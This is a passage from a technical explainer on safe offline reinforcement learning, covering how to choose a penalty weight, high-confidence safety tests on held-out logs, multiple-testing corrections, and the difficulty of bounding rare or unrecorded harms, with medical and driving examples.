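The offline procedure first rejects candidates whose estimated cost is over budget, then picks the one with the highest estimated reward. Rank correlation is a poor guide to whether the first step will work. Suppose four candidates have true costs of 6, 9, 12 and 15, and the budget is 10. An estimator that is always 5 too low gives 1, 4, 7 and 10. Its rank correlation is perfect, but all four candidates pass. A second estimator gives 8, 7, 13 and 14. Swapping the two safest candidates lowers its rank correlation to 0.8, but only the two candidates that are actually within budget pass.

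Underestimated costs become more dangerous in the second step, when the designer picks the remaining candidate with the highest reward. Policies often earn more reward by taking more risk, so an over-budget candidate that passes the first step will often be the one picked, and the designer then deploys the policy with the most serious error in its cost estimate.

A designer who can't decide between several FQE settings can use each candidate's highest cost estimate across those settings. This will reject some safe policies, but it avoids relying on one setting that happens to give low estimates. It doesn't help if every setting underestimates the cost.

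### Why the chosen candidate looks too safe

Choosing candidates by their estimates favours those whose costs look low by chance, and this effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose every candidate has a true cost of 12, the budget is 10, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Number of candidates | Chance that at least one looks safe | Average of the lowest estimate |
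|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 12.0 |
| 5 | 38% | 10.3 |
| 20 | 85% | 9.2 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 8.2 |

With 20 candidates, the lowest estimate is on average 2.8 below the true cost. Even if one of the 20 is within budget, the designer will choose an unsafe one about 84 per cent of the time when the other 19 have higher estimated rewards.

In practice the errors are rarely independent, because the candidates come from the same logs and often have similar settings. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of the 20 looks safe falls from 85 to about 49 per cent. If all the errors are identical, the chance falls to 9 per cent, but if one candidate looks safe then all 20 do, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

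More accurate estimates help. Halving the standard deviation of independent errors typically takes four times as much data, but it reduces the 85 per cent to about 7 per cent. Training fewer candidates also helps, but only if the designer decides which ones to drop before seeing their estimates. Otherwise the discarded candidates still count as part of the search.

### Most published tuning still uses the simulator

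Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues report that most papers on offline reinforcement learning avoid the selection problem by running policies in the environment and publishing the results for the best settings. CQL's developers, for example, built it on methods already tuned for the same environments, then adjusted its step size using the live performance of the trained policies. Such results show what a method can do with well-chosen settings, which a designer who has only logs may not find. The same limit applies to Chemingui and colleagues' comparisons of settings for O3SRL, which also came from simulator runs.

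In *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022) tune settings without live runs for programs that keep learning after deployment. They build a simulator from the logs and run the whole learning process in it with each setting. This might help choose a step size for A-Lag, which adjusts λ after each live episode. They expect the approach to work best for settings that matter mainly early in learning, and a cap on λ is not one of them.

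The selection experiments described here all ranked policies or value functions by reward, so they don't show how often a choice based on estimated cost would exceed a cost budget. Researchers could test this directly on the DSRL benchmark by training candidates at many penalty weights, choosing one from the logs alone, and then running them all. Repeating this with fresh samples of the logs would show how often the chosen policy was over budget and how much reward was lost by choosing cautiously.

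## How can a chosen weight be tested before deployment?

After comparing candidates, the designer has one policy, trained at one λ, whose estimated cost may be low only by luck. The held-out safety test, the last check in the offline procedure, guards against this. The designer computes an upper confidence bound on the policy's cost from the sealed data, and the policy passes only if that bound is within budget.

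### The margin for chance

For example, a task might have a single decision, for which the behaviour policy chose among four actions with equal probability. The candidate's probability for any action is at most 1, so no importance weight can exceed 4. The designer has 2,000 held-out records, tolerates a violation rate α of 0.15 and sets δ at 0.05. Multiplying each record's importance weight by its cost gives a number between 0 and 4, and the average of these numbers is the estimated violation rate.

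Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to stray from the truth. For n independent numbers between 0 and b, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true rate ≤ estimate + b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Here the margin is about 0.11, so the candidate passes only if its estimate is below about 0.04. Forty violations among the 2,000 records, each with a weight of 2, would put the estimate almost exactly at that threshold.

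The test reweights records because each one then gives a separate estimate that is right on average, so averaging many of them reduces the error. Predictions from FQE and learned simulators can all be wrong in the same direction, and fresh data don't remove that shared error. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) used 50,000 fresh records to screen policies for a simulated film recommender, counting a policy as unsafe if it was no better than the existing one. Every unsafe policy passed when the screening used a model that predicted rewards. When it used importance sampling without a margin, 10 per cent of the unsafe policies from one training method passed, as did 32 per cent of those from another.

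A doubly robust estimate can also supply separate, unbiased figures, provided that the designer fits its predictions on other data.

### From a floor on reward to a limit on harm

The first tests of this kind guarded against low reward. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, showed how to compute a lower confidence bound on an untried policy's expected reward. Their *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, published later that year, built a full procedure around this bound.

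The user sets the lowest acceptable reward and the highest acceptable chance of error, δ. The program trains on a fifth of the logged episodes, which it also uses to estimate how wide the test's margin will be. From the policies predicted to pass, it selects the one with the highest predicted reward. It then tests that policy on the other four fifths of the episodes and returns either the policy or "No Solution Found". The program tests only one policy because testing two on the same records and returning whichever passed could double the chance of error to 2δ.

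On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a simulated car must build up speed to climb a hill, the strictest version of the test never returned a new policy from 50 episodes. It could return an improved policy from 900 episodes, or from 400 if the program also limited how far the new policy could differ from the existing one. With 5,000 episodes, it found an optimal policy. In a variant that kept proposing policies as new data arrived, fewer than 0.6 per cent of the Mountain Car results were wrongly declared safe, below the permitted 5 per cent.

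A designer can use the same lower bound for cost by applying it to the harm avoided, as with the probability of staying safe. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, went further and let the user define the harm separately from the reward. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's Foundation, if it satisfies

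P(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where g measures the undesirable behaviour of whatever the algorithm returns. For a cost budget, g is E[C] − κ. Refusal counts as safe. The user therefore supplies κ and δ, and never has to set λ. The researchers argue that balancing a penalty against the main goal takes expertise or extra data analysis that many users lack, and that a program with limited data may return a harmful policy despite the penalty.

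Their main test on policies used a detailed simulator of type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before a meal, each logged record covered one day, and the safety test required that low blood sugar be no more common than under the existing treatment. The final version of the work, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019), reports 200 trials. A similar algorithm without the test often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm, which includes the test, never did, and it found better treatments with one to five months of data, compared with three to six in the 2017 version. The comparison shows that this penalty failed. A heavier one might have done better, but the user would have had no way to know how heavy it needed to be.

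The 5 per cent in such a guarantee is the share of data sets on which the procedure would return an unsafe policy. Even with a sound test, the chance that a returned policy is unsafe can be much higher if the training method rarely produces safe candidates. Suppose 1,000 teams each test one candidate. 900 candidates are slightly over budget and pass 5 per cent of the time, while the 100 safe ones pass 30 per cent of the time. Then 75 policies pass, and 45 of them are unsafe.

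### Four bounds on the same records

The choice of bound can matter more than the choice of λ. The table uses the 2,000 records from the one-step task. They include 40 violations, each with a weight of 2, so the estimate is 0.04 in every row.

| Bound | Assumptions | Margin | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Independent records, known largest weight | 0.109 | 0.149 |
| Empirical Bernstein | The same | 0.034 | 0.074 |
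| Exact binomial, after thinning | The same, and a cost of 0 or 1 | 0.018 | 0.058 |
| Student's t | Independent records, normally distributed average | 0.010 | 0.050 |

Hoeffding's margin depends on the largest value that a record could contribute, even if most contribute nothing. The empirical Bernstein bound also uses V, the variance in the records themselves:

margin = √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

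Because 98 per cent of the records contribute zero, V is about 0.08, and the margin falls by two thirds without any stronger assumption. If every violation has a weight of 2, a candidate can pass with an estimate of up to 0.105, instead of 0.04. This bound is a poor choice for small samples because of the second part of the formula. With 50 records, that part alone would be 0.70, slightly more than the whole Hoeffding margin.

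An exact binomial bound requires an unweighted count of violations in independent trials. The designer can get one from the weighted records by keeping each record with a probability of a quarter of its weight. The kept records then have the same distribution as records produced by the candidate. In this example, about 500 records remain, with about 20 violations. The bound is 5.8 per cent, the highest violation rate at which 20 or fewer violations in 500 records would occur at least 5 per cent of the time. The designer must make the random draw only once, because repeating it until the result looks good would invalidate the guarantee.

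Student's t gives the narrowest margin but has the weakest justification. It assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, which is nearly true for large samples without extreme values. Seldonian researchers call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian, and the diabetes algorithm is one of them.

The approximation is also more dangerous for cost than for reward. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues found that the t-test's lower bounds were wrong less than 5 per cent of the time in small samples from a distribution with a few very large values, like those of reweighted records. Small samples of this kind usually give low averages, as described earlier, so a lower bound on reward tends to be cautious, but an upper bound on cost tends to be too low. In the infusion pump example, 10,000 logged episodes contain no violations about 14 per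 cent of the time. The t-test's upper bound is then zero, and the candidate passes despite a true violation rate of 7 per cent.

Hoeffding's inequality avoids that mistake on the pump, but its bound is too loose to be useful. The largest importance weight over ten decisions is 357, so the margin with 10,000 episodes is 4.4, for a rate that can't exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 19 million episodes. A strict test of a long task is therefore realistic only if the candidate policy stays close to the behaviour policy.

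### Testing ten weights at once

A designer may prefer to test several candidate weights, so that a more cautious one is available if another fails. Testing several brings back the selection bias described earlier, which *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) also describes, so the test has to account for the number of weights tested.

The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of tests. With ten candidates, each test uses a δ of 0.005, and the Hoeffding margin in the one-step task grows from 0.11 to about 0.146. A candidate's estimate can then be at most about 0.004 to meet the limit of 0.15, which allows only four violations of weight 2 in 2,000 records.

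*Learn then Test* (2021), a general method for choosing a program's settings with a statistical guarantee, offers a more efficient way. The designer orders the candidates before looking at the held-out data, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. All the candidates that passed are certified together, so the designer can deploy whichever has the highest estimated reward. The natural order for safety weights is from heaviest to lightest. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) does the same with lists of recommendations, starting with short ones that are certain to meet the limit and lengthening them until a test fails.

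Here is an invented set of estimates for ten weights, with the same 2,000 records and a limit of 0.15.

| λ | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.033 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.035 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| Bonferroni | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Fixed order | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | untested | untested | untested |

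The designer can certify weights down to 5 by testing them in a fixed order, but only down to 9 with a Bonferroni correction. The candidate at λ = 3 would have passed if tested on its own, but the designer may not certify it after the fixed-order testing has stopped.

*Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), which writes the procedure with upper confidence bounds, shows most clearly why this works. The procedure can certify an unsafe candidate only if it passes the first truly unsafe one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. Any later mistakes can happen only after this first one, so they don't increase the probability of certifying an unsafe candidate.

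The argument fails if the order depends on the held-out estimates. Sorting the candidates from the lowest estimate to the highest puts the unsafe candidate with the luckiest estimate ahead of the other unsafe ones, so its chance of passing is the chance that at least one of them would pass. For ten candidates just over the limit with independent errors, that chance can reach 40 per cent. The designer can sort by λ or by estimates from the training data, since neither depends on the held-out records. A badly chosen order doesn't weaken the guarantee, but the procedure may certify nothing, as happens if training went wrong at λ = 10 and that candidate fails. *Learn then Test* therefore also allows several starting points that share δ. With two starting points, the margin in this example would be 0.12.

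### When the test steers training

The update rule for λ described earlier compares an estimated cost with the budget. Kiyohara and colleagues replace the estimate with a held-out confidence bound in their method, Safe Off-Policy Policy Gradient (Safe OPG). They work with one-step recommendations and require the policy's reward to stay above a floor. The program splits the logs in half, improves the policy on the first half, and computes L, an empirical Bernstein lower bound on its reward, from the second. It then sets

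λ ← max(0, λ − η(L − floor)),

where η is a step size. In this method λ multiplies a term that draws the policy towards logged actions that earned a reward. If the check fails, λ rises and the policy moves closer to what the logs support.

The experiments used 10,000 training steps, each with a check on the same held-out records. The policy is independent of those records only at the first check, though Kiyohara and colleagues argue that splitting the data keeps it independent. After that, the program keeps adjusting λ according to how the policy scores on the held-out half of the logs, so information from that half enters training. The paper applies a bound meant for a single test and doesn't correct for the repeated checks. Its theorem shows that some combination of policy and λ puts the measured bound above the floor, but the proof doesn't account for the chance that repeated checking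 has made the bound too optimistic.

The size of this effect is hard to calculate. If the 10,000 policies had been fixed in advance, a Bonferroni correction would double the Hoeffding margin in the one-step example to 0.22, more than the whole violation limit. But the policies depended on the earlier checks, so even that correction would not be enough in general. Still, training gets much less information from a single number than it would from a direct search for policies that pass, so the effect is probably modest.

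On the film recommender, the floor was 95 per cent of the existing policy's reward. Safe OPG never fell below it in 210 runs, which covered seven existing policies of different quality. Two methods without the safety check had 30 runs with each existing policy. One fell below the floor in all 30 runs with at least one policy, and the other in as many as 19. Safe OPG's worst run earned 97.4 per cent of the existing policy's reward, which is so far above the floor that the experiment couldn't reveal a small excess of false approvals.

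These results also don't carry over directly to harm. Some films never appeared in the logs, so they count as zero reward in the reweighted records, which makes the bound on reward cautious. For harm, the designer would again have to bound the amount avoided.

The three-way split in the offline procedure avoids the problem of repeated checks if the program adjusts λ only on the second part and leaves the third unused until training is over.

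Repeated testing also weakens a guarantee when a designer keeps updating a deployed policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* stated that the chance of accepting at least one unsafe policy over k rounds was at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ. With δ at 0.05, the limit is 50 per cent after ten rounds and 100 per cent after twenty, which is no guarantee. The experiments in the original paper also reused old test records in later rounds. The researchers acknowledged that this resembles choosing a hypothesis and testing it on the same data, but they expected their bound to be conservative enough to outweigh the bias. A designer who plans ten updates could run each test with a tenth of δ and fresh records.

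### What a passing result costs

Records kept for the test can't be used for training. Suppose a designer has 2,500 records of the one-step task. Keeping four fifths for the test gives the 0.11 margin used above. Keeping half gives a margin of 0.14, and a candidate then needs an estimate close to 0.01 to pass. Keeping only a fifth gives a margin of 0.22, and no candidate can pass, even one with no violations. But keeping most of the records for the test leaves few for training, which tends to produce worse candidates.

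Strict tests also reject good policies. Suppose a candidate's true violation rate is 0.05, a third of the limit, and its violations have a weight of 2. With 2,000 test records, it would fail the Hoeffding test about nine times in ten but almost always pass the empirical Bernstein test. The designer should choose the bound before seeing the results, because trying several and reporting the most favourable is another form of repeated testing.

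Safe OPG's safety check can greatly reduce reward. With the worst of the existing film recommenders, training without the check earned 41.5 per cent more reward than the recommender and never fell below the floor, while Safe OPG earned only 3.7 per cent more. Kiyohara and colleagues recover some of the difference by deploying up to five policies in turn and letting any surplus from earlier policies offset a shortfall in later ones. Five deployments raised the gain to 25.4 per cent, but for some of the better existing recommenders up to 3 runs in 30 fell below the floor. Averaging over deployments might suit a film service, but it doesn't suit medicine, where extra safety for earlier patients doesn't make up for injuring a later one.

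Hong and colleagues train towards a stricter limit to allow for learning errors, and this also reduces refusals. In the one-step task, a candidate with an estimated rate of 0.12 on the training data meets the limit of 0.15 but is unlikely to pass the test. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues build such a margin into language model training in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025).

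Refusing to deploy a candidate policy leaves existing practice in place, so refusal is only as safe as that practice. If a hospital's current dosing already exceeds the budget κ, refusing a candidate that would halve the harm keeps patients at the higher risk. The diabetes test avoided this problem by requiring only that the new treatment cause no more low blood sugar than the old one. A designer can likewise set κ to the level of harm under existing practice and lower it later.

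## What if violations are rare or unrecorded?

A held-out test can count only violations that appear in the logs. If the harm is very rare or nobody recorded it, a dangerous policy and a safe one can leave the same records.

### How many clean episodes are enough?

The easiest case is when the designer runs the candidate policy itself and sees no violations. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of n episodes without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, so n clean episodes give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. The usual name for this shortcut is the rule of three (*Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval*, 2021). Showing that violations occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes therefore takes about 30,000 episodes without a violation.

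Good policies often fail this test. A policy with a violation rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 episodes without a violation. A test that allows one violation needs about 47,000 episodes.

Measuring the violation rate takes far more data than showing that it is below a limit. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of episodes needed for a relative error of ε as (1 − p)/(pε²), where p is the rate. For an error of 10 per cent, that is about a million episodes if the rate is 1 in 10,000, and about 100 billion if it is one in a billion.

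Reweighted logs provide less information per episode than direct observation. For the infusion pump candidate that raises the dose with probability 0.9 at each of ten decisions, about 141 logged episodes provide as much information as one direct observation. Matching 30,000 clean episodes observed directly would therefore take roughly 4.2 million logged episodes. This conversion is rough because the effective sample size doesn't depend on which episodes contain the harm, and the rule of three doesn't strictly apply to weighted records. The thinning method described earlier gives an exact test, but it keeps only one record in 357 on average for this candidate, so keeping 30,000 records would take 10.7 million logged episodes.

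### How a test can pass on no evidence

An upper bound based on Student's t is the average weighted cost plus a multiple of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the weighted costs and n is the number of records. If the logs contain no violations, every weighted cost is zero, so the average, s and the bound are all zero, however many records there are. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes the same failure in tests of language models, where an interval based on the normal distribution has zero width if a model answers every question correctly. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the records, also gives a bound of zero because every resample contains only zeros.

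Other bounds stay above zero. The table compares them for direct, unweighted episodes without a violation, with δ at 0.05.

| Upper bound | Violations per 10,000, after 30,000 clean episodes | Clean episodes needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 0 | 2 |
| Wilson | 0.90 | 27,000 |
| Exact binomial | 1.00 | 30,000 |
| Chernoff | 2.00 | 60,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 2.87 | 86,000 |
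| Hoeffding | 71 | 150 million |

The Wilson bound stays above zero when the logs contain no violations, because it uses the variance that each possible true rate would imply instead of the variance in the records. Bowyer and colleagues prefer it to the exact bound, which they consider wider than necessary, but the exact bound is the better choice for rare harm. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, point out that the Wilson bound doesn't always reach its stated confidence, while the exact bound does. For example, if the true rate is 2.8/n, the logs contain no violations 6.1 per cent of the time. The Wilson bound is then about 2.7/n, so it falls below the true rate more often than the permitted 5 per cent. The main test by Bowyer and colleagues could hardly detect this problem, because it drew the true accuracies evenly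 between 0 and 1, and very few of them implied failure rates near 1 in 10,000.

The differences are larger with weighted records. When the 10,000 logged pump episodes contain no violations, thinning leaves about 28 records, which give an exact bound of 10 per cent. The empirical Bernstein bound on the full set is 31 per cent. Both exceed a tolerated rate of 5 per cent, so either would rule out the unsafe candidate that passed the t-test.

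Bai and Lam argue that it is circular for a designer to trust the t-based bound only after seeing, say, 30 violations. Using the count to judge whether the sample is large enough relies on the same kind of approximation that is in doubt.

### Why the logs barely determine λ

If every logged cost is zero, r − λc equals r at every step. Training at λ = 0 and at λ = 1,000 then produces the same policy, apart from random variation. Adjusting λ during training doesn't help either. An estimated cost of zero is always below the budget, so the update rule lowers λ to zero and keeps it there.

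A handful of violations is enough for λ to affect the policy but not to show which value is right. Suppose one action earns an extra unit of reward, and the logs show 3 violations in 10,000 uses of it. The trained policy avoids the action if λ is above about 3,300 and uses it otherwise. If the tolerated rate is 5 per 10,000, the action looks acceptable. But a 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from 0.6 to 8.8 per 10,000, so it's possible that λ = 1,000 is right, and also possible that only something like λ = 10,000 is safe. The two weights lead to different numbers of violations after deployment, but the logs contain too few violations to choose between them.

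When violations are rare, collecting more data narrows the choice slowly. Distinguishing a policy with 1 violation in 10,000 episodes from one with 1 in 20,000 takes about 370,000 direct episodes of each. That sample size gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

### Near misses and extreme values

One option is to count near misses, events that come close to a violation. If they are 100 times as common, estimating their rate with the same relative precision takes about a hundredth of the data. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) grade how close a simulated car comes to crashing when it has to brake behind another. The basic score is the smallest distance between the cars minus 2 metres, so a negative score counts as a crash and a score just above zero is a near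 miss. Other versions average over the whole run. The choice of measure affected how well their method learned to find the more likely crashes.

Near misses are a misleading measure of safety when policies differ in how often their near misses become violations. Suppose the existing driving policy has 100 near misses and 1 collision per 10,000 trips. A candidate policy keeps a greater distance, which halves the near misses to 50, but it brakes late when another car does come close, so one near miss in ten becomes a collision. It looks twice as safe by near misses but has five times as many collisions. Using near misses as the cost in training makes this more likely, because the policy learns to reduce near misses whether or not that reduces collisions. The designer can check the ratio of near misses to violations only if the logs contain enough violations.

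The causes may differ too. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that takes 20 images a second, misses an obstacle in 1 image out of 100, and has to miss it for a full second to cause a crash. A designer who extrapolated from brief misses, assuming they were independent, would put the probability of missing the obstacle for a full second at 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if fog hides an obstacle for a full second on one trip in a million, the crash rate is at least one in a million trips.

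Extreme value theory offers a more formal way to extrapolate. The designer picks a high threshold u for some measurement X, fits a curve to the values above it, and extends the curve to the level that counts as a violation:

P(violation) = P(X > u) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here y is the distance from the threshold to the violation level, σ sets the scale of the excesses, and ξ determines how slowly the tail thins. When ξ = 0, the second factor becomes e^(−y/σ), and when ξ is negative, the tail ends at a finite value.

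Bai and Lam warn that the results can depend on settings that are hard to choose. Even with a well-chosen threshold, ξ is hard to estimate. Suppose blood pressure falls by more than the threshold in 100 of 10,000 patients, σ is 5 units, and a violation is a fall at least 25 units beyond the threshold. The estimated violation rate is 3.1 per 10,000 if ξ is 0.2, 0.7 if ξ is 0, and exactly zero if ξ is −0.2. With 100 values above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so an estimate of 0 would not rule out 0.2 or −0.2. Reweighting the data for a new candidate usually increases the uncertainty.

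Conditional value at risk, the average cost in the worst few per cent of episodes, is a simpler measure of tail risk. But it is also zero if every recorded cost is zero.

### Labelling old episodes and collecting new ones

Sometimes the evidence exists, for example in camera footage, but nobody has examined it. Labelling a random sample of episodes can then show how common violations are. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses 200 such labels to limit the share of unsafe episodes in a training set, though this does not limit how unsafe the policy trained on it can be. For rare harm, 200 labels are too few. Even if all 200 episodes are safe, the upper bound on the violation rate is 1.5 per cent, which is 150 times a limit of 1 in 10,000.

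Reviewing suspicious episodes first finds more violations but doesn't rule them out elsewhere. If the reviewer labels the 100 most suspicious episodes out of 10,000 and a random sample of 100 from the rest, the upper bound on the violation rate in the rest is about 3 per cent even if that sample contains no violations.

New data can be more informative, if the designer can collect it safely. *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2025) uses existing logs to design a separate policy for data collection. Among policies whose expected cost in each situation is at most 1 + ε times the candidate policy's, its method, SCOPE, selects the one whose reweighted episodes should give the least noisy estimate of the candidate's reward. With ε at zero, the expected cost of collecting the data should be no higher than that of running the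 candidate.

In tests on simulated grids, SCOPE's episodes had a cost about 15 per cent lower than the candidate's, while episodes from a method designed only to reduce noise had a cost about 60 per cent higher than the candidate's. On five simulated robots, SCOPE matched the accuracy of 1,000 episodes of the candidate with a total cost 25.4 to 57.5 per cent lower.

These savings are for estimating reward. They mostly disappear when the quantity of interest is the harm itself. Let C be 1 in an episode with a violation and 0 otherwise, let p be the candidate's violation rate, and let q be the rate of the policy that collects the data. Averaging over the collected episodes, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

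E[W²C] × E[C] ≥ (E[WC])², and so E[W²C] ≥ p²/q.

After n episodes, the squared relative error of the reweighted estimate is therefore at least (1/q − 1)/n. When q is small, this is about 1/(nq), where nq is the expected number of violations during collection. A relative error of 10 per cent takes about 100 violations, whichever policy causes them. If the collecting policy must be no more dangerous than the candidate, this estimate can't be more precise than one from running the candidate for n episodes. Doing better requires other information, such as near misses that reliably predict violations.

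SCOPE also learns its costs from the existing logs. If the logs contain no violations, the learned cost is zero for every policy, so the safety constraint does not rule out any policy.

### Making failures common in a simulator

Violations in a simulator injure nobody, so the designer can cause as many as are needed for the estimate. Rare-event simulation changes the random inputs, such as sensor errors or the behaviour of other drivers, to make failures common. It then weights each failure by its probability under normal conditions divided by its probability under the altered ones. Ideally, the altered inputs would produce only failures, each in proportion to how often it normally occurs.

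Making failures more frequent in simulation can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed to estimate a policy's true failure rate. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) do this by training an adversary to control the environment. In a small grid task with a true failure rate of about 4 in 1,000, their estimate settled after an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for plain simulation.

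But producing many failures doesn't guarantee a good estimate of their probability. In Innes and Ramamoorthy's braking task, 10,000 ordinary runs contained no crashes. A simple hand-made sampler caused crashes in 748 of 1,000 runs and gave an estimated crash probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴. An adaptive sampler, which learned from the runs that came closest to a crash, caused crashes in 52 of 100 runs and gave an estimate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The simple sampler's crashes were so improbable that they accounted for almost none of the total crash probability. With only 100 runs, its estimate was even lower but looked precise, because the standard error was less than a fifth of the estimate.

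Corso and colleagues describe a related danger, in which a search settles on one kind of failure and misses the others, so the estimate leaves out their probability. To address this, they learn several samplers and combine the results.

All of these estimates apply only to the simulator. Innes and Ramamoorthy modelled their detector's errors on real traffic images, but they left out false alarms and acknowledge that weather and time of day probably matter. A simulated crash probability of 10⁻¹⁵ doesn't measure the risk on a foggy road that the simulator can't represent. Building the simulator from the logs alone doesn't solve this if the logs contain no violations, because the model then has no data on what leads to them. Rare-event simulation is more useful when independent knowledge supports the simulator, as with the physics of braking, than when the dangerous mechanism is unknown, as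 with a patient's reaction to an untried dose.

### Harm that goes unrecorded or surfaces late

Some violations are common but often go unrecorded. If staff report half of them, regardless of the situation or action, every estimated cost is half its true value. The ranking of candidates by cost is still right, but training on r − λc with the recorded costs has the same effect as using the true costs with half the weight. A designer who knows the reporting rate can correct for this by doubling the recorded costs.

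Under-reporting is more dangerous when the reporting rate varies with the action. Suppose one candidate policy has a true violation rate of 4 per cent and mostly takes actions whose harms staff report 90 per cent of the time. A second has a true rate of 6 per cent but tends to discharge patients early, so only half of its violations reach the hospital's records. Their estimated rates are 3.6 and 3.0 per cent, so the designer picks the second policy, which is more harmful. The designer may also choose too heavy a weight if a safety driver reported every incident on certain routes, because candidates that favour those routes will look worse than they are.

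Delays in recording violations have a similar effect. Suppose a quarter of violations are recorded within a month and the rest within a year. If a hospital changed its practice a month ago and the violation rate rose from 2 to 4 per cent, the records since the change show a rate of at most 1 per cent. Actions typical of the new practice then look half as dangerous as those typical of the old one. Leaving out episodes less than a year old removes this bias but discards the most recent data. Alternatively, the designer can divide the recorded violation rate for recent episodes by the share of violations normally recorded by the time episodes are that old, provided the new practice hasn't changed the delay.

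Gaps in the records can also depend on the outcome itself. In *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove that when records stop early, standard estimates remain unbiased if the recorded history fully explains dropout, but can be biased if dropout also depends on the unseen outcome. In the sepsis data they use, patients who died had shorter records and more severe organ failure. Their correction gives more weight to records that were less likely to remain in the data, so a violation with a 1 in 4 chance of staying on record counts four times. This requires a model of dropout, and an analyst can't tell from the logs alone whether dropout depends on the outcome.

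Later events may reveal what an individual entry omits. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, use the next recorded situation to fill in a missing outcome. For example, suppose that 80 per cent of patients with a violation go to intensive care afterwards, compared with 10 per cent of other patients. The method looks for a value b for each destination that averages 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise:

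0.8 b(intensive care) + 0.2 b(ward) = 1

0.1 b(intensive care) + 0.9 b(ward) = 0.

Solving for b gives 1.29 for intensive care and −0.14 for the ward. If 17 per cent of the patients with missing outcomes went to intensive care, b averages 0.10 across all patients with missing outcomes, so about 10 per cent of that whole group had a violation. A version of FQE then uses the filled-in costs.

The method assumes that the next situation doesn't itself affect whether staff record the outcome. Intensive care units may well report incidents more reliably than ordinary wards, which would break this assumption. The method also needs some recorded violations to learn the figure of 80 per cent. Both this method and the one by Wang and colleagues work only if we know which outcomes are missing, but in many incident logs an unreported violation looks exactly like an episode with no violation.

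### When a guarded trial is worth more than further analysis

Suppose a hospital has one policy that it knows to be safe and another, trained with a lighter penalty weight, that would save 20 euros per patient. If the hospital values the harm from a violation at 50,000 euros, the lighter weight is better only if it adds fewer than 4 violations per 10,000 patients. From the logs, the hospital estimates a 70 per cent chance that the lighter weight adds 1 violation per 10,000 patients and a 30 per cent chance that it adds 20. The expected increase is 6.7, which is more than 4, so on this evidence the hospital should keep the heavier weight.

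Over 100,000 patients, that choice forgoes 1.5 million euros if the lower rate is true, while deploying the lighter weight would lose 8 million euros if the higher rate is true. If both rates fit the logs equally well, analyzing the logs further can't change how likely each rate is.

A trial can help distinguish the lower violation rate from the higher one. Suppose the hospital tries the lighter weight on 1,000 patients while a nurse checks every dose and counts each dangerous one as a violation. The chance that she finds none is 90 per cent at the lower rate and 14 per cent at the higher. A clean trial, with no violations, therefore cuts the probability of the higher rate from 30 to 6 per cent. The expected number of added violations falls from 6.7 to 2.1 per 10,000 patients, which is low enough to justify the lighter weight. Deploying it only after a clean trial is worth about 625,000 euros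 on average, before the cost of the trial. At 50 euros a patient, the nurse's time costs 50,000 euros. If she stops nine out of ten dangerous doses, the trial adds an average of about 0.07 violations that reach patients, compared with 0.67 without her.

A trial of 100 patients would be worthless here. Even if it recorded no violations, the expected number of added violations would still be about 6 per 10,000, so the hospital would keep the heavier weight. Rarer harm needs a larger trial. If both possible rates and the break-even rate were a hundred times lower, the hospital would have to include all 100,000 patients it planned to treat to learn as much as it would from 1,000 at the current rates.

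## Which errors remain however much data is logged?

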